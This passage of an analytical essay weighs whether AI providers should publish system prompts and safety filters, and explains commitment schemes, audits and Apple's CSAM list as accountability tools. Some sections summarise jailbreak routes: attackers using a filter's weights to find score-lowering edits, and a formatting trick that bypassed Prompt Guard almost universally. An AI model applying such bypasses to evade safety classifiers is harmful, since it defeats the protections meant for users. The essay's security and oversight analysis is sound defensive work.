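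For example, take λ = 5 and *K* = 1. After 10,000 hours of open testing, an attacker with the code needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw. After 10,000 hours of closed testing, someone with the code would need only 2,000 hours. An attacker without the code is five times slower, so he also needs 10,000 hours.

A provider can try to avoid this result by testing the filter with full access while attackers have none. Let *I* be the hours of inside testing and *O* the hours of useful outside testing. While the filter stays hidden, an attacker needs about (λ*I* + *O*)/*K* hours to find a flaw. If the filter is public, the attacker needs (*I* + *O*)/*K* hours. The table uses invented hours, again with λ = 5 and *K* = 1.

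| Situation | Inside hours | Outside hours if hidden | Outside hours if public | Attacker's hours if hidden | Attacker's hours if public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders do all the testing | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Outsiders do most of it | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 11,000 |
| Insiders do most of it | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 51,000 | 11,000 |
| Outsiders help only if the filter is public | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 11,000 |

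Secrecy helps a great deal when the provider does most of the testing itself, but it reduces security when it drives away outsiders who would have done most of the testing. The result also depends on λ, for which Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 in mature software. λ may be much higher for filters, because an attacker with a filter's weights can compute which changes to a request will lower its score. In the last row, secrecy becomes the better choice once λ exceeds 11.

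Anderson's proof assumes that there are many independent bugs, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one immediately. Filters probably do have many bugs, but they probably violate the other assumptions. Attackers search for weaknesses deliberately, and one idea often works in many wordings. Retraining may fix a whole family of jailbreaks or create new ones. Someone who finds a jailbreak may also keep it secret, in which case the testing doesn't improve the filter unless the provider notices.

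Anderson accepted that openness can make a difference in practice, and he wanted people to look for the conditions under which it helps or hurts security. Some of his examples count against hidden filters. For about twenty years, banks had protected cash-machine PINs with special processors that few people outside the industry had examined. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Anderson also thought that testers paid by the vendor were often much worse at finding flaws than people who want to break a system. A provider that relies on its own testers may therefore overestimate how safe its hidden filter is.

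### What happened when providers published

Anthropic has published core system prompts for its chat apps since August 2024, though not every version, and not its filters or thresholds. Readers can't confirm that a given conversation used the published text. Public evidence that attackers have benefited is lacking, but this is only mildly reassuring because Anthropic often changes its prompts and models together, which makes any effect hard to isolate. The company has kept publishing for two years, which suggests that it doesn't think the practice does much harm.

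Elon Musk's company xAI began publishing the system prompts for its chatbot Grok after a failure. On May 14, 2025, Grok started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process. It promised to post Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could see and comment on every change. It also announced stricter internal checks and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

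The public prompts proved useful but limited within two months. When Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, reporters found a recent addition to the prompt on GitHub that encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. xAI removed it. A few days later, the company blamed different instructions, which it quoted, and said that a software update had made them active for about 16 hours. GitHub shows when xAI changed the public file but not which instructions xAI's servers gave the model, so outsiders had to rely on the company's explanation. The harm in both episodes came from bad instructions, and publication made the second one easier to investigate.

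Outsiders can examine a published filter much more closely than a secret one. In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a language model trained to label requests and answers as safe or unsafe. Anyone can download its weights and see how it scores their own examples. But Meta did not release the full set of training examples. Outsiders also cannot tell from a downloaded copy which version or threshold a particular company uses, or whether the company runs the filter on every request.

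Another Meta filter shows how publication can help both sides. In July 2024 the company released Prompt Guard, a small classifier for detecting jailbreaks and similar attacks. Within days, a researcher at the security firm Robust Intelligence had compared its weights with those of the public model Meta had built it from. The comparison led him to a trivial formatting change that, according to the firm, raised the success rate of attacks from under 3% to nearly 100%. He reported the problem to Meta and published it, so both attackers and people who relied on the filter could then learn about the weakness. It is not known how many attackers used it or would have found it anyway.

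Like OpenAI's open classifiers, these may be filters that their maker could expose without much harm. But Prompt Guard shows that λ can be large, since one person used access to its weights to find a nearly universal bypass in a few days.

### Prompts that became public anyway

Providers that hide their system prompts often fail to keep them hidden. In February 2023, within days of Microsoft launching its Bing chatbot, users published its instructions, including its internal code name, Sydney. Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the instructions were genuine. In August 2025, 404 Media reported that the prompts for several Grok personas, including a "crazy conspiracist", had become public. The unpublished rules that Fable 5.1 gave Willison in 2026 may be another example, if the model reproduced them accurately.

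A provider should therefore write every system prompt assuming that the public will read it, as Kerckhoffs would have advised. Trying to suppress a leak can make matters worse. Anderson recalls that after Citibank sought a court order to stop him and two colleagues from discussing flaws in cash-machine security, the three published their findings before the hearing, and people downloaded the report over 110,000 times.

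However, leaks are a poor substitute for publication. They happen unpredictably, may be incomplete, and can mix real instructions with text the model made up. Readers of the Bing prompt knew it was genuine only because Microsoft chose to confirm it. If a provider has published a commitment to its prompt, outsiders may be able to check a leaked copy without the company's help, depending on what else leaked with it.

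## How to commit to a hidden prompt, filter or threshold

The way a provider computes a published commitment determines whether outsiders can use it to check a leaked system prompt. A careless method can also reveal a secret threshold, or let the provider swap in a different filter later.

A commitment has the form C = Com(m; r), where m is the data, such as the text of a system prompt, and Com is a public procedure. The provider picks r at random, keeps it secret and publishes C. To open the commitment, the provider gives m and r to someone, who runs Com on them and checks that the result is C.

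*Commitment Schemes*, an online textbook chapter, compares this to handing over a message in a locked box. The recipient can't read the message without the key, and the sender can no longer change it. The comparison is a little misleading because C is usually a short value that doesn't contain the data, so if the provider deletes the prompt, nobody can recover it from C.

### Two games

A useful commitment must be hiding and binding. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) defines each property through a game.

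In the hiding game, an outsider writes two prompts, m₀ and m₁. The provider picks one at random, commits to it with a fresh random value r, and shows her the commitment C. She then guesses which prompt it was. Blind guessing would be right half the time, and the scheme is hiding if no realistic amount of computing lets her do noticeably better. The test is demanding because she knows both prompts word for word.

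In the binding game, the provider wins if it produces one value C and two openings, (m, r) and (m′, r′), that both pass the check although m and m′ are different. It may prepare everything in advance, including C. The scheme is binding if the provider's chance of winning is negligible. A provider that could win might show a strict filter to an auditor and a lax one to a court, and both filters would match the commitment.

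No scheme can withstand unlimited computing power in both the hiding and binding games. Suppose even an outsider with unlimited computing power can learn nothing about m from C. Then for every other prompt m′ there must be some r′ that gives the same C, or she could rule m′ out. A provider with the same power could find that r′ and win the binding game. Designers therefore have to choose whether hiding or binding will depend on the limits of real computers. A provider would rather have unconditional hiding, which protects its old prompts from future computers, while the public has more reason to want unconditional binding.

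### Hashes and salts

The simplest commitments use a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, produces 256 bits. Any change to the data produces a hash that looks unrelated to the original. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

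To commit to a prompt, the provider draws a fresh 256-bit salt (a long random value) and computes

C = SHA-256(salt ‖ prompt),

where ‖ means that one follows the other. The salt plays the part of r. Its length has to be fixed. Otherwise a provider that had committed to "Never discuss weapons" could later claim that the word "Never" was the end of the salt and that the prompt was "discuss weapons".

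To win the binding game, the provider would need two different inputs with the same hash. The best known general method takes about 2^128 attempts, far too many to carry out, and nobody has published such a pair for SHA-256. This doesn't guarantee hiding, because, as *Commitment Schemes* points out, a function could make such pairs impossible to find and still reveal the first bit of every message. The standard argument that hash commitments are hiding treats the hash as a completely random function. For SHA-256 this is an assumption, though cryptographers have tested it for over twenty years.

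Without a salt, the commitment may not hide anything. A threshold between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values. If a provider published the plain hash of its threshold, anyone could hash all 101 values and see which one matched. The table shows how much work a salt adds for an attacker who can make a billion guesses per second, which is realistic for a single graphics card.

| Length of salt | Possible inputs | Time to try them all |
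|---|---|---|
| No salt | 101 | under a millionth of a second |
| 16 bits | 6.6 million | under a hundredth of a second |
| 32 bits | 434 billion | about 7 minutes |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10^79 | about 4 × 10^62 years |

The salt must also be unpredictable. If a provider's software derived it from the time in seconds, an attacker who knew the year would have only about 3.2 billion combinations to try.

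The same weakness affects other short or predictable data. In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes that the operator of a chat API sign a record linking each request to its answer, with a hash in place of the request. Guan warns that someone who sees the record could recover a predictable request by hashing likely candidates. A random value from the user's software prevents this, but AEX only encourages including one and does not require it.

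A system prompt is far too long to guess, but if the provider publishes an unsalted hash of it, anyone with a leaked copy can hash the copy to check whether it is genuine. If Microsoft had published such a hash for its Bing prompt, readers of the 2023 leak would not have needed the company's confirmation. If the provider used a salt, outsiders can't test the copy unless the salt leaked as well, so the provider can decline to say whether the copy is real.

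In the unsalted test, a match shows that the copy is genuine, but a mismatch may only mean that the model misplaced a comma when reproducing its prompt.

An outsider can always win the hiding game against an unsalted hash by hashing both prompts and seeing which one matches. This may be acceptable for a system prompt, since journalists can check leaks and attackers learn only that the text they already have is correct. A provider that expects its prompt to become public anyway gives up little by leaving out the salt, but a commitment to a threshold always needs one.

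The provider has to store the salt as carefully as the data. Without the salt it can't open the commitment, so a provider that doesn't want to open one could claim to have lost the salt. Binding prevents the provider from opening the commitment to different data, but it can't force the provider to open it at all. Any agreement to use commitments should therefore treat a missing salt as a failed check.

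### Commitments to numbers

Proving a statement about data inside a hash, such as "this threshold is below 0.50", takes a lot of computation. Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, described a commitment that makes such proofs much easier when the data is a number. It has the form

C = g^m h^r,

where g and h are public numbers, and everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. The provider again picks r at random.

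A toy version uses the prime 23, with g = 4 and h = 9. The powers of 4 leave only 11 different remainders when divided by 23, so m and r can each be any whole number from 0 to 10. Suppose the provider commits to m = 3 with r = 5. Then 4^3 leaves a remainder of 18, 9^5 leaves 8, and 18 × 8 = 144 leaves 6, so the provider publishes C = 6.

An outsider who sees the 6 can work out which r would go with each possible m:

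| m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

For every possible m, exactly one r produces the same commitment, and the provider was equally likely to pick any r. The commitment therefore tells the outsider nothing about m, however fast her computer is. Because Pedersen's commitment is unconditionally hiding, its binding has to depend on the limits of real computers.

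The table also lists all the ways to cheat. Because 4^8 leaves remainder 9, anyone who knows the exponent 8 can rewrite C as g^(m + 8r). The original opening gives 3 + 8 × 5 = 43, and m = 4 with r = 9 gives 4 + 8 × 9 = 76. Both sums leave remainder 10 when divided by 11, so both pairs of values open the same commitment. In real use, the numbers are so large that nobody knows how to find a second opening without the exponent.

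Pedersen also proved the converse, that anyone with two openings can calculate the exponent. It equals (m − m′) / (r′ − r) modulo 11. In the toy case this is (3 − 4) / (9 − 5) = −1/4, which is 8, because 4 × 8 = 32 equals −1 modulo 11. Cheating is therefore at least as hard as finding the exponent, which is the discrete logarithm problem. Nobody has found a fast way to solve it on ordinary computers, but a large quantum computer could. A provider with one could open its old commitments to any value it chose, although outsiders still could not read them.

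Nobody, especially the provider, should be able to choose h by first picking an exponent. Pedersen suggested that h be chosen by a trusted centre or by several participants who toss coins together. *Commitment Schemes* recommends hashing a public phrase to obtain the numbers, so that no one can choose an exponent in advance, and advises users to check that this was done. It cites an electronic voting system from Scytl and Swiss Post as a real case in which someone could have exploited a known exponent.

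Pedersen commitments make it easy to show that two secret numbers are equal. Suppose the provider commits to the same threshold again the next month, this time with r = 7, and publishes 3. It then reveals that r has gone up by 2. Anyone can check that 6 × 9^2 = 486 leaves a remainder of 3. This shows that the threshold has not changed, without revealing what it is.

### Proving that a threshold is below a limit

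A provider may want to show that a filter's threshold is 0.50 or lower without revealing the exact value. It can do this with a range proof, a kind of zero-knowledge proof that a committed number lies between two stated values.

Suppose the secret threshold is 0.38. The provider writes it in hundredths, as m = 38, and commits to m in a group of realistic size. Anyone can divide g^50 by the commitment to get a commitment to 50 − m. To show that the threshold is at most 0.50, the provider has to prove that this hidden number, 12, is not negative.

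The difficulty is that exponents wrap around, as hours do on a clock, so no exponent is truly negative. If the threshold were 0.60, then 50 − m would be −10, which in this arithmetic is the same as an enormous positive number with over seventy digits. The provider therefore proves that the hidden number is small:

1. It writes 12 in binary with seven digits, 0001100, and commits to each digit separately.
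2. It proves that each committed digit is 0 or 1. A commitment to 0 is a power of h, and a commitment to 1 is g times a power of h. The provider shows that it knows the right exponent for one of these two cases without showing which.
3. Anyone can combine the seven commitments, giving each digit its place value (64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 or 1). The result should be a commitment to the same number as 50 − m, and the provider proves this with the equality check described above.

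Seven binary digits can only express numbers from 0 to 127, so a provider with a threshold of 0.60 could not complete the proof. *Ped91 Commitments*, an online summary of Pedersen's paper, notes that Bulletproofs also use his commitments. Bulletproofs are a newer type of proof that makes range proofs much shorter.

With a second range proof, the provider could show that its threshold was at least, say, 0.30, so users would know that it had not set the filter to block almost everything. The provider could also prove that it has not raised the threshold since last month, without revealing either month's value. Dividing last month's commitment by this month's gives a commitment to the amount by which the threshold fell, and the provider then proves that this amount isn't negative.

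All of these proofs are only about the number, so they provide little evidence of safety unless the provider also commits to the classifier and doesn't change it.

### One published value for eight components

If a provider hashes each hidden component separately, it can show its filter to one auditor and its prompt to another. With a single hash for all of them, an auditor would need to see every component to check any one. In an April 2026 post, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published separate hashes for its report on an undisclosed flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and for the code that exploits it. Anthropic can therefore prove later that it had the report without releasing the code.

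A Merkle tree allows the same kind of selective opening with only one published value. Suppose a provider has these eight components:

1. the template for the system prompt
2. the rules for filling in its changing parts
3. the filter's weights
4. the filter's threshold
5. the code that prepares text for the filter
6. the program that decides what to do with a score
7. the main model's weights
8. the rules for which customers get which version

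The provider hashes each component with its own salt, which gives eight values, L₁ to L₈. It then hashes these in pairs (L₁ with L₂, L₃ with L₄, and so on) to get P₁₂, P₃₄, P₅₆ and P₇₈. Hashing those in pairs gives Q₁₂₃₄ and Q₅₆₇₈, and hashing these two together gives the root. The provider publishes only the root.

To open the filter's weights, the provider gives an auditor the weights, their salt and the three hashes L₄, P₁₂ and Q₅₆₇₈. The auditor then uses them to recompute the root.

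| Step | The auditor hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the salt and the filter's weights | L₃ |
| 2 | L₃ and the supplied L₄ | P₃₄ |
| 3 | the supplied P₁₂ and P₃₄ | Q₁₂₃₄ |
| 4 | Q₁₂₃₄ and the supplied Q₅₆₇₈ | the root |

If the result equals the published root, these are the weights the provider committed to. Apart from the weights, the provider has sent only 128 bytes. A tree with a million components would need twenty hashes instead of three.

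The auditor has also received L₄, the hash of the threshold. If the threshold had no salt, the auditor could find it in at most 101 guesses. The same would be true if the provider had used the same salt for every component, because the auditor now knows the salt for the filter's weights. Each component therefore needs its own salt.

With only eight components, the provider could publish L₁ to L₈ as a list. Unlike the root, the list would show how many components there are and, if the provider kept the old salts for unchanged ones, which ones it had just changed.

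The provider should also put a different tag in front of each kind of input before hashing it. In the tree above, P₃₄ is the hash of two 32-byte values, and the input to a component's hash also starts with a 32-byte value, the salt. A dishonest provider could present L₃ as a salt and L₄ as a component. Guan prevents this in AEX by starting each hash input with a label, such as "AEX-REQ-V1" for requests or "AEX-RESP-V1" for answers. The provider should also state publicly what each position in the tree holds. Otherwise it could commit to a strict threshold in one position and a lax one in another, and decide later which to call the real one.

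### What to fix for a real service

A commitment only covers what went into it. If the provider leaves out a detail that affects the service's behaviour, it can change that detail later and still open the commitment correctly.

| Component | What the provider should fix | What it could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | the exact text, and what may go in each gap | add instructions through a gap |
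| Filter | its weights, their number format, and the text it receives | show the filter only part of a conversation |
| Threshold | the number, the scale, and whether an equal score counts | rescale the scores |
| Decision program | the code, the order of steps, and what happens if a filter fails | deliver unchecked answers when the filter is slow |
| Choice of version | which customers, regions and products get which components | exempt some customers from the filter |

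For text, the provider has to fix the exact bytes. An extra space at the end of a prompt changes the hash, and so does storing "é" as an "e" plus an accent instead of as a single character. Structured data can vary in more ways, since two programs may list the same fields in a different order or write the same number as 1 and 1.0. AEX deals with this by converting each request to a standard form before hashing it. A provider could do the same with its settings, or keep the original file and hash that.

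A server can hash a filter with eight billion two-byte weights, or 16 gigabytes, in about a minute. Deciding what the commitment must cover is harder. Companies often compress weights to save money, which slightly changes the scores, so a request just above the threshold may end up just below it. If a filter reuses the main model's calculations, as the first classifier of Cunningham and colleagues does, the commitment must also include the main model's weights, because changing them could alter the filter's scores.

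The decision program matters as much as the filter. In the test by Sharma and colleagues, an error in such a program let flagged text through. Committing to the program would not have prevented the error, but an auditor who opened the commitment could have identified the faulty version.

A system prompt usually contains parts that change, such as the date. If the provider hashed the complete prompt, it would need a new commitment every day. A more practical option is to commit to a template, such as "Today's date is [DATE]. Answer politely.", along with a rule that [DATE] must be a calendar date. Anyone who opens the commitment can then fill in a date to reconstruct that day's prompt. If the template also had an [EXTRA] field with no rule, the provider could put any instruction there, and the commitment would prove almost nothing about the prompt.

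Providers can't write rules in advance for everything that goes into a prompt. Stored memories, search results and documents differ from one conversation to the next, so the provider would have to commit to them separately for each request. AEX has two features that would help:

- The user's software can list the fields that it wants the record to cover, and the hash also records which of those fields were absent. If an intermediary adds an instruction to a field that was empty, the hashes no longer match.
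- A service can add a second hash for the request as it stood after permitted changes, with a signed receipt from each company that changed it. Users can then see that someone rewrote their request, and who did it, although not necessarily what the new text was.

Commitments also need start and end times. Anthropic can often adjust its classifiers within days of learning about a jailbreak, so a commitment to them might soon be out of date. The provider would have to publish a new root with every change, ideally before the change takes effect. In an emergency it might publish the root an hour late, and the public record should show the delay.

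### What the published value leaves open

The root alone reveals very little. A provider can commit to an empty prompt or to a filter that never blocks anything, and the root will look as random as any other. Even opening the commitment doesn't prove that the prompt or filter is any good. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) argues that cryptographic tools can show that an authority applied the same rules in every case, but stresses that consistent rules can still be bad policy.

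Luck and colleagues show how a committed model can pass an audit and still perform badly if the provider sees the auditor's test data before committing. For decision trees, one trick was to put each test example in the training data and surround it with near copies that had different labels. A tree trained honestly on this data learned the right answers only in tiny regions around the test examples. In one attack, a model was over 99% accurate on the auditor's data but less than 30% accurate on new data from the same source. The commitment still worked as intended, because the audited model was the one deployed.

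These experiments used models much simpler than a modern safety filter, but the same trick could work on a filter. A provider that knew the test questions could train its filter to block those questions and little else. Auditors can guard against this by choosing new questions after the provider has committed. Six of the nine published auditing schemes that Luck and colleagues examined were at least partly vulnerable, often because they relied on public test data.

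A commitment can't show that it is complete either, and Guan says that AEX does not prove the absence of hidden prompts. The provider can at least sign a statement that the eight components are the only ones. If an employee or a court later finds another, the signed statement is evidence that the provider misled the public.

A commitment also doesn't show that the service uses what the provider committed to. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) considers a developer who claims to run a certain guardrail but skips it or runs an altered version. A commitment to the advertised guardrail would still open correctly. Ruling this out requires evidence for each request, which secure hardware or zero-knowledge proofs can provide.

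Finally, a provider may give different people different roots. Binding stops it from opening one root in two ways, but it can still give a regulator one root and a newspaper another, each correct for a different prompt. The regulator and the newspaper will notice only if they compare roots. If the provider signs each root together with its date, two conflicting roots for the same service and date prove that it cheated. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) proposes that governments acting under secret rules record their commitments on a public blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers, so that officials cannot back-date them.

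Even a carefully run system may not prove when a commitment was made. Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of software flaws listed 7,349 hash commitments at the start of November, and it keeps the hashes of withdrawn entries visible. But the "date committed" comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it. Outsiders can be sure a commitment existed only from the day someone independent saved a copy.

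## Opening a commitment only to auditors

A published root doesn't show whether the committed filter works, so someone outside the company has to examine it. A provider that wants to keep the filter secret can open the commitment to an auditor alone. The public still has to trust the auditor's judgement, but the provider can't later dispute which version of the filter the auditor examined.

### From commitment to signed finding

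Suppose a provider wants an auditor to check how well its filter blocks requests for help with weapons. The audit could go as follows:

1. The provider publishes a signed, dated root for its eight components, and someone independent saves a copy.
2. The auditor agrees in writing to keep the components confidential. The agreement should leave the auditor free to publish an unfavourable finding.
3. The provider hands over the relevant components, their salts, and the other hashes the auditor needs to recompute the root.
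4. The auditor recomputes the root with its own software and compares the result with the saved copy. If they differ, these are not the components the provider committed to.
5. The auditor reads the code and tests the filter on new questions, written after step 1 so that the provider could not train the filter on them.
6. The auditor signs and publishes a finding that names the root.

In an ordinary audit report, the auditor might state only that it examined the filter in use in March. If that filter later let through something dangerous, the company could claim that the auditor had seen a different version, and nobody could check. If the auditor's finding includes the root, a court could order the company to open the same commitment, and the court would see what the auditor saw. The root also protects the auditor from blame for a version it never examined.

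The finding should be specific enough for readers to see its limits. This one is invented:

| Part of the finding | Example |
|---|---|
| Root | begins 7c41e09a, published on March 3 |
| Components opened | filter's weights, threshold, text preparation code, decision program |
| Components not opened | both parts of the system prompt, main model's weights, rules for customers |
| Tests | 2,000 new harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones |
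| Results | the filter blocked 1,964 of the harmful requests and 31 of the harmless ones |
| Payment | a fixed fee from the provider |
| Validity | this root only, until June 3 |

The auditor never saw the rules for customers, so the provider could exempt its largest client from the filter and the auditor's finding would still be true.

### Opening less, or to more people

Because the components are in a Merkle tree, the provider can open one to an auditor without revealing the others. A specialist in political bias could read the system prompt without seeing the filter's weights. Opening components separately limits what each auditor can leak, but it doesn't suit components that can only be understood together, such as a threshold and its classifier.

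An auditor can also open components at random. If one of eight components is bad, an auditor who opens two has only a one-in-four chance of finding it. Sampling works better on thousands of similar items. For example, a provider could commit to a log of every score its filter gave last month, and the auditor could rerun the filter on a random sample of the logged requests. If a fraction *f* of the entries are false and the auditor checks *c* entries, the chance of finding at least one false entry is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*c*.

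| Entries checked | 1% are false | 5% are false | 20% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 160 | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An auditor learns about as much from 160 entries whether the log holds ten thousand or ten million. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (2025) measured how much time sampling saves in a protocol that checks data against hashes. Checking everything took time proportional to the amount of data. With fairly relaxed requirements, a sample of fewer than 200 blocks was enough, and the check finished within seconds.

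The provider must not know the sample in advance, so the auditor should draw it after the provider has published the root. The auditor could use the numbers from a public lottery, so that nobody can suspect the auditor and provider of arranging the sample together.

Someone also has to decide how much data goes into each hash. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes the extremes for a device that hashes an AI data centre's traffic. The device could hash every network packet separately, which would require storing a huge number of hashes but recomputing very little in a check. Or it could hash a whole month of traffic together, and a check would require recomputing the whole month. Hashing more data together is also worse for privacy, because with a monthly hash the auditor would have to see a month of conversations to verify one.

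If the public doesn't trust any single auditor, a provider can ask three to examine the same root. All three should have to publish their findings, because otherwise the provider could show only the favourable ones.

The provider can also require several auditors to cooperate to open the commitment. It encrypts the components and their salts, leaves the encrypted file with an archive, and divides the key among the auditors. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021) describes the usual method, Shamir's secret sharing, in which recovering a secret takes at least a chosen number of shares.

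In a toy version with three auditors, any two can recover the key. All numbers are remainders after division by 11. Suppose the key is 7. The provider picks another number at random, say 3, and adds it to the key once for the first auditor, twice for the second and three times for the third. The sums are 10, 13 and 16, so the shares are 10, 2 and 5. The first two auditors can find the random number by subtracting the first share from the second, which gives −8, or 3 after adding 11. They then subtract 3 from the first share to get the key, 7. One auditor alone learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key, some random number would give a share of 10.

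A dishonest provider could hand out useless shares. In *Secret sharing scheme based on hashing* (2023), the distributor publishes a hash of each share so that participants can check that theirs is on the list. That check doesn't show that the shares can be combined to recover the key. Pedersen commitments, which were invented for this problem, let each auditor confirm that its share is consistent with the others before anyone needs the key. This kind of archive also protects against a provider that claims to have lost its salt.

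Finally, the provider can promise to open the commitment to everyone after a fixed delay, such as a year after it retires a system prompt. Anyone could then check the auditor's finding, which gives the auditor a reason to be careful. This works better for prompts than for filters, because publishing a retired filter could expose weaknesses in its successor. The provider might have to wait until it has replaced the filter several times, or release only the threshold and the decision program.

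### Apple's hidden list of images

On August 5, 2021, Apple announced a system that combined several of these ideas. iPhones would look for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among photos that users were uploading to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage service. The filter was a list of fingerprints of known images, which made it much simpler than an AI classifier. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) supplied the fingerprints.

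Apple needed to keep the list secret. In *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, a review that Apple published, the outside cryptographer Bellare agreed that the list should not become public or known to users. An offender who had it could check which images were safe to keep. But iPhone owners had good reason to want proof that the list contained nothing else, such as photos from a political protest.

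The fingerprints came from NeuralHash, a perceptual hash. Unlike SHA-256, a perceptual hash is meant to give the same result for a photo and a resized or black-and-white copy. The matching worked like this:

1. Apple encrypts, or "blinds", every fingerprint with a key that only Apple knows. As Educated Guesswork, a computer security blog, explains, it stores the result in a table at a position that depends on the fingerprint. Apple fills the empty positions with random data.
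2. Every iPhone receives the table as part of its operating system.
3. When a user uploads a photo, the phone computes its NeuralHash, looks up the corresponding position, and uses the entry there to make an encryption key. It encrypts a small copy of the photo with this key and sends it to Apple in a "safety voucher".
4. Apple's server can work out the same key only if the photo is on the list. The phone never learns whether there was a match.
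5. A further layer of encryption keeps even the matching vouchers closed until the account has enough of them. Each voucher contains one share of the key to this layer, so the server can recover the key only when it has enough shares.

In this system the threshold was a number of matches on one account. Apple at first refused to disclose it because, according to a report carried by TechYes, abusers might use the number to evade detection. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, later said it was about 30. Knowing the number was of limited use to offenders, because they would not know which of their images counted toward it.

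In a review of the system's security, Apple (2021) explained how it chose the threshold of 30. In its tests, NeuralHash produced three false matches on 100 million ordinary photos and none on about 500,000 pornographic images of adults. To be safe, Apple assumed a false-match rate of one in a million, about 33 times the rate it had measured on the ordinary photos. It then set the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion.

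Apple said only that it had assumed a library larger than any real one, but the size can be estimated. If false matches are independent, a library of *N* photos has an average of *N*/1,000,000 of them. The chance of 30 or more reaches one in a trillion when the average is about 5.8, so Apple must have assumed roughly six million photos. An ordinary user has far fewer, so their risk would be far below one in a trillion. But false matches may not be independent. Someone might have forty shots of the same scene that all match the same entry, which would be enough to pass the threshold unless the system counts near-copies only once.

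The calculation doesn't cover deliberate attacks either. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* points out that someone who knew a listed fingerprint could make an innocent-looking picture with the same fingerprint. This requires knowing how NeuralHash works, which Apple had not disclosed. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from existing Apple software and produced two images with the same fingerprint. Apple said the extracted version was not the final one.

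### How outsiders could have checked the list

Apple couldn't inspect the original images because NCMEC was the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that could legally possess them. It therefore planned to accept a fingerprint only if at least two child safety organisations in separate jurisdictions had submitted it. If an American organisation sent fingerprints A, B, C and D and a foreign one sent C, D and E, only C and D would go into the table. A single government could not add a protest photo by pressuring its own organisation. The rule would also exclude genuine abuse images that only one organisation knew about.

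With each version of its operating system, Apple would publish a root hash of the encrypted table, along with the threshold. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported that users could compare this hash with the one on their device, and that Apple had promised an independent review in an internal memo.

The auditor would verify the link between the root and the organisations' lists. Each organisation would provide a statement identifying the full list it had sent, without handing over the images or fingerprints. Apple would then prove to the auditor, in a secure room on its campus, that it had built the table only from fingerprints that the lists had in common, with nothing added, removed or changed. A participating organisation could also do this audit itself.

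The root was more useful to Apple's customers than a similar root would be to chatbot users. Each iPhone had its own copy of the table, so the owner could check whether its root matched the one Apple published. A chatbot's filter stays on the provider's server, where users can't inspect it.

Apple also followed much of Kerckhoffs's advice. It published the matching protocol, in Apple's words "to inform the public how the protocol works", and relied on a secret blinding key. In *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, another review that Apple published, Pinkas reported that he had confirmed the security proofs. Critics mostly attacked the parts of the system that those proofs did not cover.

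### Why the critics were not satisfied

On August 10, before Apple had released the details of the audit, Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple’s Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021) complained that neither users' devices nor the public could verify what Apple was scanning for. It also complained that NCMEC's internal process was not transparent. Apple's root and auditor addressed part of the first complaint but not the second, because an auditor could confirm that two organisations had submitted the same fingerprint without knowing what the picture showed.

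Educated Guesswork accepted the general logic of the scheme but doubted that it would give much assurance. Two governments could each agree to add pictures the other objected to, perhaps through Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Apple could also give everyone the same table and still treat users differently, by including images of interest to many countries and using a filter on its servers to decide which matches counted for each user.

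The blog's other main objection was that users would have to trust the phone to report its own root. Apple replied in its review that security researchers could inspect the code that calculated the root. But that inspection would cover the software Apple distributes, and a tampered phone could run different software and still display the right root. Most of the code was also not public, so researchers would have had to reverse-engineer the compiled program.

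Apple's main answer to the fear of a corrupted list was human review. After 30 matches, a second perceptual hash on Apple's servers would check the small copies of the photos, and employees would then look at them. If someone had slipped a protest photo onto the list, the reviewers would see that it was not abuse material and would not report the account. Apple also promised to refuse any government request to add other images. New America replied that the technical parts would work just as well without the reviewers. It also objected that Apple had built a way to search for "bad things" using a list it "does not control and cannot audit". New America had joined more than 90 other civil society organisations in urging Apple to abandon the plan.

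Some of the strongest criticism came from people who had worked on the same problem. In *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication*, Kulshrestha and Mayer had designed ways to match images without revealing the list or the user's other content. On August 19 they published an article in *The Washington Post* whose headline, as listed on Kulshrestha's website, included the words "concluded the tech was dangerous".

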